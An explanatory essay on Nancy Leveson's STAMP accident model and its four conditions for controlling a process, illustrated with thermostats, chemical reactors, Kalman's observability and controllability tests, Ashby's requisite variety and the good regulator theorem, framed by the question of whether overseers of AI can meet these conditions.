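# The four conditions for controlling a process in STAMP, and whether overseers of AI can meet them

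## What is STAMP, and which four conditions does it start from?

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of how accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist turned safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and expanded on it in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

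An accident model is a set of assumptions about what causes accidents. Investigators use one to decide which facts to collect after a crash, and engineers use one to look for hazards in a design before it is built. Most older models treat an accident as the last event in a chain of failures. Leveson's model, STAMP, treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a process goes outside safe limits even though someone or something was responsible for keeping it within them.

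STAMP is therefore based on control theory, from which Leveson takes four conditions for controlling a process: the controller needs a goal, the power to act, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. Her controllers include thermostats and flight computers, but also pilots, refinery managers, chief executives and government agencies. So the conditions also seem to apply to a person or institution that has to keep an advanced AI system within limits.

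### The control loop

A household sets its thermostat to 20 degrees. The thermostat is the controller, and the room is the controlled process. The set point, the value the controller has to maintain, is 20 degrees. A temperature sensor measures the state of the room, and a heating element is the actuator, the device through which the controller changes the process. An open window or a cold night is a disturbance, an influence on the room that the thermostat does not control.

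Suppose the sensor reads 18 degrees. The thermostat compares the reading with the set point and switches the heating element on. As the room warms, the sensor reports the rising temperature, and at 20 degrees the thermostat switches the element off. Engineers call these measurements feedback, and they call the arrangement a loop because the result of each action is measured and sent back to the controller, which uses it to choose the next action.

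The thermostat also needs a process model, which is the set of assumptions about the process that a controller acts on. Leveson writes that a thermostat's model may contain only the current temperature, the set point and perhaps a few rules about how temperature changes, while an air traffic control system needs a model with many variables. Every process model must include how the system's variables should relate to one another (the control laws), their current values, and how the process can move from one state to another. This information is built into the wiring or code of an automatic controller, and a human controller holds it as a mental model.

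Delays enter the loop at several points. An actuator may take time to respond to a command, a delay engineers call dead time. The process has a time constant, the time it takes to react, and a sensor may take readings only at intervals. A radiator that stays hot after the thermostat has switched it off will heat the room past 20 degrees. These delays limit how quickly and how fully a controller can counter a disturbance, and the controller may also have to infer delays that it cannot observe.

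Now suppose someone puts a lamp next to the sensor. The sensor correctly measures the warm air around it, and the thermostat correctly leaves the heating off. The heating element would work if switched on, but the room still gets cold. Better parts would not help, and neither would a second thermostat on the same wall, because nothing is broken. Leveson designed STAMP with accidents like this in mind.

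### From chains of failures to unenforced constraints

In a chain-of-events model, one failure causes the next until the loss occurs. Preventing the loss means removing a link, or adding backup components so that several things have to go wrong at once. Leveson grants that this works well for relatively simple systems and for losses that begin with a broken physical part. Her two main objections to using it in other cases are that analysts choose the links more or less at will, and that some accidents contain no failure that could start a chain.

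Leveson illustrates the arbitrariness with the loss of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Nobody disputes that the pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and later typed R into the flight management system, the computer that was helping to navigate. In that computer R stood for another beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven ways to connect the two events, including that the captain skipped the usual check by the other pilot, that the approach chart used R for Rozo while the computer did not, that the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate identifiers, and that no single international standard covered electronic navigation databases. Each of the seven fully explains the sequence, so the choice among them may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

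The choice of where to stop tracing causes backwards is just as arbitrary. Before the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, a maintenance worker left out a slip disk during a pipe-washing operation, and an analyst could end the chain of causes with him. But the plant's owners had cut the workforce, put off maintenance and eliminated refrigeration, and a similar leak had occurred the year before with less severe results. Leveson argues that if this error had not set off the disaster, some other small error would have.

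Her example of an accident without a failure happened at a batch chemical reactor in England, and the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described it in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water into a reflux condenser, which cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the software should leave all controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that the oil level in a gearbox was low, so it sounded the alarm and held everything constant, as specified. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, so the reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

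Leveson concludes that no component failed, which is partly a matter of definition. In her definition, a component fails only when it does not perform its intended function, which depends on the requirements engineers specified for it. The software met its requirements, so it did not fail in this sense, however bad the requirements were. A critic might prefer to say that the people who wrote the instructions failed. Either way, more reliable valves would not have prevented the release, and a backup computer running the same instructions would have held the water at the same low rate.

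Reliability and safety are thus different properties. Engineers can test a valve on a bench to estimate how long it will keep meeting its specification, but the test can't establish whether the valve is safe, because that depends on what it connects to and what else is happening in the plant at the time. Leveson uses the systems theory term "emergent" for such properties, which belong to the whole system and have no meaning for its individual parts. In the 2004 paper she uses Charles Perrow's term "system accident" for losses that arise from the interaction of working parts, and in the book she calls them "component interaction accidents".

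If safety depends on how the parts interact, then preventing accidents means limiting those interactions. These limits are called safety constraints, and they replace events as the model's basic concept. According to Leveson, an accident happens because the design or operation of a system did not enforce a safety constraint. This includes accidents in which a part fails. In the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, an O-ring did not seal a small gap in a joint, so the design did not enforce the constraint that hot gas must stay inside. The analyst then has to ask why engineers chose that design, and why managers did not act on the signs of erosion found after earlier flights.

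Leveson derives the reactor's constraints from the top down, starting with the requirement that the temperature stay below a certain level. The designers chose to control the temperature with a condenser, which added the constraint that water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. Because software operated the valves, the programmers also needed a constraint on the software, requiring the water valve to be open whenever the catalyst valve is.

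Taken literally, this last constraint would not have prevented the accident. By Leveson's account, some water was already flowing when the alarm sounded, but too little, so software that enforced the constraint could still have overheated the reactor. To keep the temperature within its limit, the constraint would have had to specify how much water was needed and override the general order to leave everything alone. Engineers can therefore make mistakes when they derive constraints, and a controller can enforce a flawed constraint without preventing the hazard.

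A constraint also differs from the purpose of the system. The purpose of a chemical plant is to make chemicals, and keeping toxins away from the neighbours is a limit on how it may do so. The two can conflict, as when air traffic controllers could handle more aircraft by letting them fly closer together, but doing so would make a collision more likely.

Designers can sometimes enforce a constraint without a controller. In the reactor, for example, a mechanical interlock could have kept the catalyst valve shut while the water valve was closed. Leveson calls this a passive control, one that maintains safety by its presence, as a fence or a containment vessel does. An active control has to detect a condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond, all before the loss occurs. It is more flexible than a passive control but can fail in more ways. The four conditions concern active control,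 since a fence can keep people away from a machine without having a goal or observing anything.

### Control structures

Most systems have more than one controller. For example, a pilot supervises an autopilot, an airline supervises the pilot, and a regulator supervises the airline. Leveson calls this hierarchy a safety control structure. Controllers at each level impose constraints on the level below through a downward channel and receive feedback through an upward channel about how well that level is meeting them.

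Her general diagram for a regulated American industry has the legislature at the top. The next level has regulatory agencies, industry associations, unions, insurers and courts. Company management is below that, followed by the managers of projects and operations, and the human and automatic controllers of a physical process are at the bottom. Laws, standards, company policies and work instructions pass down the levels, while feedback passes up through incident reports, audits, test results, congressional testimony and accidents. The diagram has two of these hierarchies side by side, one for developing the system and one for operating it. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, has to tell airlines what conditions of use it assumed, and it needs to hear from them how the aircraft performs.

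Ontario's public water supply shows how the parts fit together. The hazard is that people may drink water contaminated with *E. coli* or other harmful matter. Leveson derives two constraints from this hazard. Nothing may compromise water quality, and if something does, public health measures must reduce the risk of exposure, for example by notifying people. She then makes the provincial government responsible for setting up regulatory bodies, paying for them and checking that they do their job. Local utilities have to add enough chlorine to kill bacteria, measure how much remains, and act if the measurement suggests contamination. They also need laboratory analysis of water samples, which is more accurate than measuring residual chlorine but takes longer.

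Delays grow longer towards the top of the hierarchy. Officials can take years to write or change a standard, and by then the technology may have moved on. Organisations commonly respond by delegating decisions to lower levels, where information arrives sooner. Leveson accepts this only if the higher levels state explicitly which values the decisions must serve and keep enough feedback to check whether they do. She requires that responsibility for every constraint lie somewhere suitable in the structure, but she doesn't think safety always needs a government regulator. She prefers company managers to take on the responsibility where they are willing and able, since they control the design and operations directly.

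People who supervise automation need a model of the physical process and also a model of the automatic controller between them and the process. Leveson cites surveys in which many operators of high-technology systems did not understand how their automation worked.

### The four conditions

Both texts list the conditions in the same order and in almost the same words. The 2004 text numbers the conditions but doesn't name them. In the 2011 book, Leveson names them and adds that engineers use actuators to act on a process and sensors to observe it. Later in the book, when she introduces process models, she matches each condition with a part of STAMP.

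| Name in 2011 | Leveson's wording | In a thermostat | Part of STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal condition | "The controller must have a goal or goals" | Keep the room at the set point | The safety constraints that the controller must enforce |
| Action condition | "The controller must be able to affect the state of the system" | Switch the heating element on and off | The downward control channels |
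| Model condition | "The controller must be (or contain) a model of the system" | The temperature, the set point and a few rules about how temperature changes | The process model |
| Observability condition | "The controller must be able to ascertain the state of the system" | Read the temperature sensor | The upward feedback channels |

The match is closest for action and observability, where Leveson describes the two sides of the loop. Her goal condition is narrower than the one in control theory, where any target counts as a goal. In STAMP, the goal has to be a safety constraint. A chemical plant manager who pursues only output therefore meets the general condition but not Leveson's. The reactor software similarly had valves to operate, sensors to read and instructions to follow, but no constraint linking the cooling water to the catalyst.

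Leveson gives the model condition particular weight, because a controller can choose a sensible action only if it has the current state roughly right and can estimate what the action will do. The Mars Polar Lander had working sensors and engines. When its landing legs deployed during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software registered these as a touchdown and shut down the descent engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left his mooring wrongly believing that the car deck doors were shut. Leveson thinks that a mismatch between the process model and the process can explain most component interaction accidents.

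She presents the four conditions as necessary for controlling a process, but she does not say that they are sufficient. A thermostat with a correct set point, an accurate sensor and an adequate model will still fail to maintain the temperature in a hard frost if the heating element is too small.

### Where the list comes from

In the 2004 paper, Leveson credits the whole list to W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). For the model condition, she also cites a theorem that Conant and Ashby published in 1970. In the book, she gives a single numbered reference for the list, without naming an author beside it.

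Ashby was a psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House in Gloucester. He wrote the book for physiologists, psychologists and sociologists who wanted to use cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener had defined as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. The book certainly covers the subject of Leveson's list. The last of its three parts, on regulation and control, includes chapters on the error-controlled regulator and on requisite variety, Ashby's law that a regulator needs enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it must counter. An earlier chapter has a section on systems that an observer can see only incompletely. But none of the chapter or section headings mentions a set of conditions for control, and Leveson gives no page number.

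The later article gives a reason to doubt that Ashby listed these four conditions together in 1956. In its abstract, he and Conant write that people had until then regarded making a model of the system as optional, one of many ways to design a regulator. Ashby is unlikely to have written that if he had already published a list that required a model. More probably, Leveson or someone she had read later condensed his ideas into the list and added the 1970 result. That result is also narrower than the condition it supports, since Conant and Ashby claim it only for regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple".

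Another possible source of the names is "Dynamic decision making", a 1992 article by the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer about how people control complex systems. Leveson cites it in 2004 as a source on that field of research, not for the conditions. Fredrik Elg, in *An approach for understanding learning and decision making in complex dynamic systems*, credits Brehmer with the view that a correct model of the situation is the most important component of a correct decision. That view is close to the model condition, but Elg does not attribute the other three conditions to Brehmer or use the four names, so his summary does not establish where Leveson found them.

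Leveson does not derive the four conditions where she states them, in either the paper or the book, and the citation to Ashby does not point to a derivation. So anyone who wants to require a controller to meet the conditions has to defend each one separately.

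## What exactly do the goal, action and observability conditions demand?

Leveson gives each condition one sentence and does not say how fully a controller has to meet it. A thermometer that may be wrong by five degrees still gives a thermostat some information about a room, and a heater that can warm the room by only one degree can still affect its state. Control theory has exact definitions of what a controller can observe and what it can bring about, and a safety constraint makes the goal exact too.

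### The goal as a set of safe states

The word "state" has a technical meaning here. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined it as the smallest set of numbers needed now to predict how a system will behave later. For a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough, regardless of how the car reached them.

In control theory, the goal is usually a single state, called the set point. In Kalman's paper the desired state is zero at all times, so the controller has to return the process to zero from whatever state a disturbance leaves it in.

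A safety constraint instead divides the possible states into safe ones and hazardous ones. In Leveson's example, the power must never be on while an access door is open. One of the four combinations of power and door is hazardous, and the goal is to stay in the other three. Other constraints limit a quantity, such as the force with which the Mars Polar Lander could touch down. If x(t) is the state at time t and S is the set of safe states, the goal is to keep x(t) in S at every t. An order to "keep the plant safe" isn't yet a goal in this sense, because somebody still has to specify which states belong to S.

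A safety goal is stricter than a set point in one way, because it must hold "at every t". A thermostat can overshoot by a degree, settle, and still meet its goal, but a controller fails if it lets the power come on even once with the door open. The safety goal is looser in another way, because the process may move anywhere inside S. A plant manager can use that freedom to make more chemicals.

The controller has to keep the process within the subset of S from which it can still prevent a violation. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour two metres from a wall is in S, because it has not hit anything, but it is outside this subset, because its brakes cannot stop it in time. The size of the subset depends on the actuators, the sensors and the delays between them.

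### Observability

Imagine a plant with a reactor and a storage tank, both warmer than they should be. The reaction gives off more heat as it gets hotter, so the reactor's excess temperature grows by a factor of 1.1 every minute. The tank loses heat to the air, and its excess halves every minute. If r is the reactor's excess in degrees, s is the storage tank's, and k counts the minutes, then

r(k+1) = 1.1 r(k)

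s(k+1) = 0.5 s(k)

At the start the reactor is 2 degrees too warm and the tank is 4 degrees too warm.

Suppose the plant's only instrument measures the tank. It reads 4, then 2, then 1, and it would give the same readings if the reactor were 20 degrees too warm. After 19 minutes the reactor is more than 12 degrees too warm, while the instrument reads almost zero. More readings or a faster computer would not help the operators, because the reactor does not affect the instrument.

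Now suppose the engineers replace it with an instrument that reports the sum of the two excesses. The first reading is 6, which could mean 2 and 4 but also 5 and 1. A minute later the reading is 4.2. The controller now has two equations:

r + s = 6

1.1r + 0.5s = 4.2

Subtracting half of 6 from 4.2 leaves 1.2, which must equal 0.6r, so r was 2 at the start and s was 4. The controller can work out both temperatures from one instrument because they change at different rates and it knows those rates.

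Kalman calls a system completely observable if readings over some finite time are enough to determine its state exactly, whatever that state is. For a linear system, in which every change is a fixed multiple or sum of the current values, there is a simple test. Write the process as x(k+1) = Fx(k) and the readings as y(k) = Hx(k). Here x lists the n state variables, the matrix F contains the rules by which they change, and H describes what the sensors measure. Then stack these rows:

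H, HF, HF², …, HFⁿ⁻¹

Each row shows how one reading depends on the starting state. The system is completely observable if and only if the stack has rank n, meaning that it has n independent rows, none of which is a combination of the others. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) gives an equivalent test that uses columns instead of rows.

In the plant, n is 2, so the test requires a rank of 2. An instrument on the tank gives the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0.5). One is half the other, so the rank is 1 and the test fails. An instrument that reads the sum of the two excesses gives (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.5). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the test passes. If the tank's excess were also multiplied by 1.1 each minute, the rows would be (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.1), and the rank would drop to 1 again. A total excess of 6 would then give readings of 6, 6.6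 and 7.26 however the heat was divided between the vessels.

The American engineer Elmer Gilbert (1963) writes that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that "cannot be ascertained" from its outputs, using the same verb as Leveson's condition. A sensor can leave such a gap even when its designers meant it to measure the right thing. Leveson describes accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which operators sent a command to a valve and received a signal that the valve had responded. The wiring detected only that power had reached the valve, which had not moved.

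### Detectability and the size of errors

Many controllers can manage with less than complete observability. If the instrument measures only the reactor, the rank is 1, because the tank never affects the reading. But the tank's excess keeps halving, so a controller given only the fact that it began below 40 degrees can infer that it is below 0.04 degrees ten minutes later. Control theorists call a system detectable if everything its sensors miss dies out by itself. If the instrument measures only the tank, the plant isn't even detectable, because what the instrument misses is growing.

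Detectability was not designed as a safety criterion. A tank that starts 40 degrees too warm will cool down without being observed, but if the limit is 12 degrees too warm, the tank will first spend more than a minute above it.

The rank test also assumes perfect readings. The controller calculates the reactor's starting excess by subtracting half of the earlier reading from the later one and dividing by 0.6. If each reading of the sum can be wrong by up to 0.1 degrees, the worst error in the result is (0.1 + 0.05) / 0.6, or 0.25 degrees.

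Suppose the tank's factor is 1.05 instead of 0.5, so that its excess grows a little more slowly than the reactor's. The rows are now (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.05), the rank is still 2, and the plant passes the test. But the controller has to divide by 0.05, the difference between the two factors, and the worst error rises to (0.1 + 0.105) / 0.05, or 4.1 degrees. If the instrument shows 5.9 and 6.5 when the true sums are 6 and 6.4, the controller will calculate that the reactor began 6.1 degrees too warm instead of 2.

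| Tank's factor per minute | Rank | Worst error in the reactor's starting excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 degrees |
| 1.05 | 2 | 4.1 degrees |
| 1.1 | 1 | No limit |

So observability is also a matter of degree, although the test gives only a yes or a no. With a factor of 1.05, a controller can cut the worst error in the starting value from 4.1 degrees to about 0.27 by waiting ten minutes and comparing the first reading with the one at the end. But in those ten minutes, the reactor's excess grows from 2 degrees to 5.2.

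### Action

Controllability is the corresponding property for actuators. Kalman calls a state controllable if some sequence of control actions brings it to zero in a finite time, and he calls a system completely controllable if this is true of every state. When the controller can add an input u, the process becomes x(k+1) = Fx(k) + Gu(k), where G describes which variables the actuator changes. The test is that the columns

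G, FG, F²G, …, Fⁿ⁻¹G

have rank n. Kalman shows that the two tests are mirror images: exchange inputs for outputs and reverse the direction of time, and a controllable system becomes an observable one.

A cooling line that runs only through the tank gives the columns (0, 1) and (0, 0.5). The rank is 1, and the reactor keeps heating up whatever the controller does. A line that changes both vessels by the same amount gives (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.5), with rank 2. The controller can then bring the starting excesses of 2 and 4 degrees to zero in two minutes by cooling both vessels by about 2.37 degrees and then warming them by 0.18.

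If the tank's factor is 1.05, the plant is still completely controllable. But to bring both vessels to zero in two minutes, the controller must first heat them by 39.8 degrees and then cool them by 46.2. In between, the reactor is 42 degrees too warm and the tank 44. This satisfies Kalman's definition, which concerns only where the process ends up, but it violates a safety constraint with a limit of 12 degrees. Controllability alone therefore can't establish that a controller can enforce a constraint.

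Real actuators also have limits. Kalman cites a well-known result that when the input is bounded, the controller can bring the growing parts of a system back only from a bounded region. Suppose that a separate cooler on the reactor can remove at most 1 degree a minute. At an excess of 10 degrees, the reaction adds 1 degree a minute and the cooler removes it, so the temperature stays constant. The cooler can lower the temperature if the excess is below 10 degrees, but above that the temperature rises even with the cooler at full power. A reactor at an excess of 11 degrees is still within a 12-degree limit, but it will break that limit eight minutes later even if the cooler runs at full power throughout.

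As with observation, there is a weaker requirement than complete control. Control theorists call a system stabilisable if everything its actuators cannot influence dies out by itself. A system with a cooler only on the reactor meets this requirement, because the tank cools without help.

### What tests from outside can miss

Testing a system by applying inputs and recording outputs depends on both controllability and observability. Kalman shows that any linear system divides into four parts, according to whether the inputs can influence a part and whether the outputs reveal it. If the system starts at rest, the test records depend only on the part that is both controllable and observable. If the plant's actuator and instrument are both on the tank, every test will show a process that settles down, and the records will contain nothing about the reactor.

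His physical example is an electrical network with a coil and a capacitor of matched sizes. The voltage source changes one combination of the magnetic flux and electric charge that has no effect on the measured current, but it cannot change another combination that does affect the current. Starting from rest, the network responds just as a resistor would.

These theorems hold for linear systems with a finite number of state variables, assumptions that Kalman calls "very restrictive but standard". One can't calculate the rank of a government agency, but one can ask of any system whether two different states would produce the same readings. Kalman compares his result with an earlier theorem by E. F. Moore about finite automata, which are machines that move between a limited number of separate states. Moore's theorem also concerns what one can distinguish by experiment, and it doesn't require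 linear algebra.

### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety applies to controllers that have to choose from a short list of responses and can't adjust an input as finely as they like. Ashby presents regulation as a game in which one player chooses a disturbance, the regulator learns what it is and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. The regulator tries to keep the outcomes within an acceptable set.

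The law assumes that for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so no letter appears twice in a column of the table below. The regulator's best choices are in bold.

| Disturbance | Response X | Response Y | Response Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | d | g |
| 2 | **b** | e | h |
| 3 | **c** | f | i |
| 4 | d | g | **a** |
| 5 | e | h | **b** |
| 6 | f | i | **c** |
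| 7 | g | **a** | d |
| 8 | h | **b** | e |
| 9 | i | **c** | f |

With nine disturbances and three responses, the regulator can hold the outcomes to a, b and c, but to no fewer than three outcomes. Each outcome occurs only once in a column, so with three columns each outcome can cover at most three disturbances. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby also measures variety by its logarithm, and then the variety of the outcomes is at least that of the disturbances minus that of the responses.

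Three outcomes is only the minimum, and a less favourable table of the same size might leave more. Whether three is few enough depends on the goal. The regulator needs no more responses if a, b and c are all safe, but it needs nine if only a is safe.

The regulator in the game can also observe exactly which disturbance has occurred before it responds. Suppose instead that its sensor can only sort the nine disturbances into three groups of three. It must then give the same response to all three disturbances in a group, so by Ashby's assumption each group produces three different outcomes. Even with nine responses available, it could not reduce the total number of outcomes below three. A coarse sensor can therefore limit a regulator as much as having few responses.

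Engineers often design systems so that Ashby's assumption doesn't hold. An emergency stop, for example, leads to the same outcome, a stopped machine, after many different faults. The law therefore applies only where no such catch-all response exists, or where its drawbacks are too great to use it. It doesn't prove that a controller has to be as complicated as the process it controls.

### Delays

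The three delays in a control loop affect control differently. During dead time, before the actuator responds, nothing changes. A simple process then covers about 63 per cent of the distance to its new level in one time constant, so the first effects are visible early but the full effect comes late. Feedback delay, such as the wait between sensor readings, is the time between a change in the process and the controller detecting it.

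Leveson, following Brehmer, says that dead time and time constants require a controller to predict when an action will be needed. Suppose the reactor's cooler takes three minutes to start. In that time the excess grows by a factor of 1.1³, or 1.331, so the controller has to order cooling before the excess passes 7.5 degrees for the cooler to start before it reaches 10.

When feedback is delayed, the controller has to predict when an action will take effect and when the resources it used will be free again. An operator who orders cooling, sees no change for two minutes and orders the same amount again may have ordered twice what the reactor needs. A fire chief who doesn't know that a crew has put out its fire can't send that crew to the next one.

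To meet these demands, a controller may have to act without waiting for feedback. In feedforward control, for example, a caretaker turns up the heating when frost is forecast, before any thermometer in the building shows a drop in temperature. If the forecast is wrong, the caretaker will make the wrong adjustment.

All three delays occur in TCAS II, the system that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft. It calculates the distance to the other aircraft from the time messages take to travel there and back, and it uses measured altitudes, which may differ from the true ones. The pilot acts as the actuator, needs time to react and may not follow the advice. The aircraft then climbs or descends only as fast as its performance allows. A warning at the moment of danger would come too late, so the designers have to make the system warn pilots early enough to allow for all of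 these delays.

Periodic readings can also hide a change completely. Kalman shows that a system controllable with continuous signals can become uncontrollable when the controller acts only at fixed intervals, if the interval matches the system's own oscillation. By the mirror-image rule, a system can lose observability in the same way. If a temperature rises and falls once a day, an inspector who reads it at noon every day will see a constant value.

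### What "ascertain the state" has to mean for safety

Few controllers of real processes have complete observability, which Leveson's phrase might seem to require if read literally. Safety requires less than that in one way and more in another.

It requires less because the constraint may involve only part of the state. Kalman defines observability for one combination of the state variables at a time, and a system is completely observable only if every combination is observable. If the safety limit concerns the reactor, its controller needs to know r but not s. This holds even if the tank is heating up unobserved, provided that a hot tank is harmless and does not affect the reactor.

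It requires more because the knowledge has to arrive in time and with small enough errors. In the example of the instrument that reports the sum, let us say the limit on the reactor's excess is 12 degrees. The calculation gives the excess at the time of the first reading, so the result is a minute old when the second reading comes in, and we assume it takes another minute to reach the controller. The table adds one difficulty at a time, with the figures rounded down.

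| Difficulty added | Estimated excess by which the controller must order full cooling |
|---|---|
| None, only the limit itself | 12 degrees |
| The cooler removes at most 1 degree a minute | 10 degrees |
| It takes three minutes to start | 7.5 degrees |
| The estimate is two minutes old | 6.2 degrees |
| The estimate may be wrong by 0.25 degrees | 5.9 degrees |
| The estimate may be wrong by 4.1 degrees instead | 2.1 degrees |

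With the smaller error, the controller has to act at about half the limit. With the larger error, it has to act at 2.1 degrees. The reactor may then be anywhere from well below normal to more than 6 degrees too warm, so most of the alarms could be false.

How much false alarms matter depends on the action. If cooling costs nothing and does no harm, the controller can leave it on permanently and hardly needs to observe the reactor. If cooling spoils the product or creates another hazard, the controller has to distinguish the states that need cooling from those that don't. For safety purposes, ascertaining the state means making that distinction while the action can still work.

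## Does every controller need a model of what it controls?

Leveson cites a theorem for only one of the four conditions, the model condition. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claim to have changed model-making "from optional to compulsory" for anyone who wants to regulate a system well. But they prove a weaker claim than the one in their title, and their sense of "model" is much less demanding than Leveson's.

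### The good regulator theorem

In the theorem, a system's state depends on chance. A regulator chooses an action, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. We can use the batch reactor from the accident in England as an example by reducing it to three states and two actions. Half the time no catalyst is flowing, a quarter of the time it flows slowly, and a quarter of the time it flows fast. The regulator can open or shut the cooling water valve.

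| State | Probability | Outcome with the valve shut | Outcome with the valve open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catalyst | 1/2 | Normal | Too cold |
| Slow catalyst | 1/4 | Too hot | Normal |
| Fast catalyst | 1/4 | Relief valve lifts | Normal |

A regulator here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and they measure this by the entropy of the outcome:

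H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes. If the valve is always open, the reactor is normal half the time and too cold the other half, which gives an entropy of 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2). If the valve is always shut, the entropy is 1.5 bits. A regulator that opens the valve whenever catalyst is flowing keeps the reactor normal all the time, so the entropy is zero.

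The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator, in the same state, sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. For example, it might toss a coin when the catalyst is flowing fast and act correctly otherwise. The reactor is then normal with probability 7/8 and the relief valve lifts with probability 1/8, which gives an entropy of about 0.54 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so a regulator that opens the valve every time does better, which means the regulator with the coin was not optimal.

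An optimal regulator might still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. If the reactor had two identical water valves, the regulator could randomly choose which one to open. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex", because it could always use the same valve without changing the outcome. Their theorem is therefore that the simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so its action is a function of the state.

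| State | Action |
|---|---|
| No catalyst | Shut the valve |
| Slow or fast catalyst | Open the valve |

Slow and fast catalyst need the same action, so the regulator can treat them as one state, and two actions are enough for three states. The theorem does not require every state of the system to have its own counterpart in the regulator, although Conant and Ashby's abstract says that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, which would normally mean this. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) recommends the theorem as a tool for designing AI, and it also describes good regulation as a one-to-one relationship, which the theorem does not support.

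### Objections to the theorem

The rule in the second table lists responses, such as opening the valve when catalyst is flowing, but not what would happen if the valve stayed shut. That information is in the first table. Whoever worked out the rule needed it, but the regulator can follow the rule without it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth writes that the theorem's original paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. He points out that a regulator that repeated the system's state as its output would count as a model of that system.

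A regulator can satisfy the Good Regulator Theorem even if it ignores the system. If one action leads to the same outcome in every state, the simplest optimal regulator always takes that action. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), Alfred Harwood does not think it makes sense to call such a regulator a model of anything.

An outcome can also have low entropy without being safe. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, or about 177 Celsius. The temperature is almost perfectly predictable, so the thermostat is a good regulator by this measure. Conant and Ashby mention another measure, under which a regulator succeeds if the outcome falls within a set of good events, and a safety constraint works this way. But then the step with the coin no longer holds, because a regulator can choose at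 random between two safe outcomes without doing any worse. A regulator that takes only one action per state can still do equally well by picking a safe action wherever one exists, but this tells us little about models.

The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the true state, which few real controllers can do. Conant and Ashby distinguish between regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance and those that respond to the error it produces. A cow regulates its blood temperature in both ways. When its skin senses icy air, its body produces more heat before the blood has cooled. If the blood cools anyway, a centre in the brain responds to the drop. Conant and Ashby consider control by error inferior because some error has to occur first, so the outcome can never be perfectly constant.

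A controller that acts on causes seems to need some knowledge of the process, since its response has to fit an effect that has not happened yet. But this argument depends on the timing of the response, not on the theorem.

### A repair that requires memory

Wentworth starts his repair by giving the regulator an imperfect reading instead of the true state. He also replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The regulator then needs only the probability that a reading implies for each state, because the same action is best for any two readings that imply the same probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also covers imperfect readings, as well as outcomes that depend partly on chance.

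A regulator of this kind acts as if it had estimated the state, but it might get its actions from a lookup table without storing any estimate. To show when a regulator must store an estimate, Wentworth lets information arrive in two stages and limits what the regulator can keep from the first stage.

A night operator reads a plant's instruments and leaves a note for the morning operator, who sees the note and that day's production order but not the readings. If the plant makes only one product, the note can just say "open the water valve". If the order might be for any of a hundred products, the note has to include any information that one of those orders could make relevant. Wentworth proves that, under certain conditions, the shortest sufficient note is equivalent to a list of the probabilities of all the plant's possible states, given the night's readings. He calls this list a model.

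His conditions are that the regulator decides optimally, that information arrives in stages, that the regulator has a reason to store as little of it as possible, and that later information can present many different decision problems. The last condition is very demanding. If one set of readings implies a 30 per cent chance that the catalyst is contaminated and another implies 31 per cent, some possible order must require different actions in the two cases. Real plants are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, but the example gives a reason to expect that a controller has to remember more about the state if it faces a wider range of later decisions.

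### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a different result with a similar name, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976 for linear systems. It concerns controllers that must cancel a persistent disturbance completely.

Suppose a room needs 3 kilowatts of heat to stay at 20 degrees, and the heater's output is proportional to the shortfall in temperature. At 20 degrees there is no shortfall, so the heater gives no heat and the room cools. It settles at some lower temperature, where the shortfall is just large enough for the heater to replace the heat the room loses. A controller that adds up the shortfall over time can hold the room at 20 degrees. It keeps raising the output while any shortfall remains, and once the room settles, the accumulated total keeps the heater at 3 kilowatts.

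That total is the internal model. It matches the heat loss, although no instrument measures the loss directly. If the loss rose and fell every day, the controller would need a component that could produce the same daily cycle.

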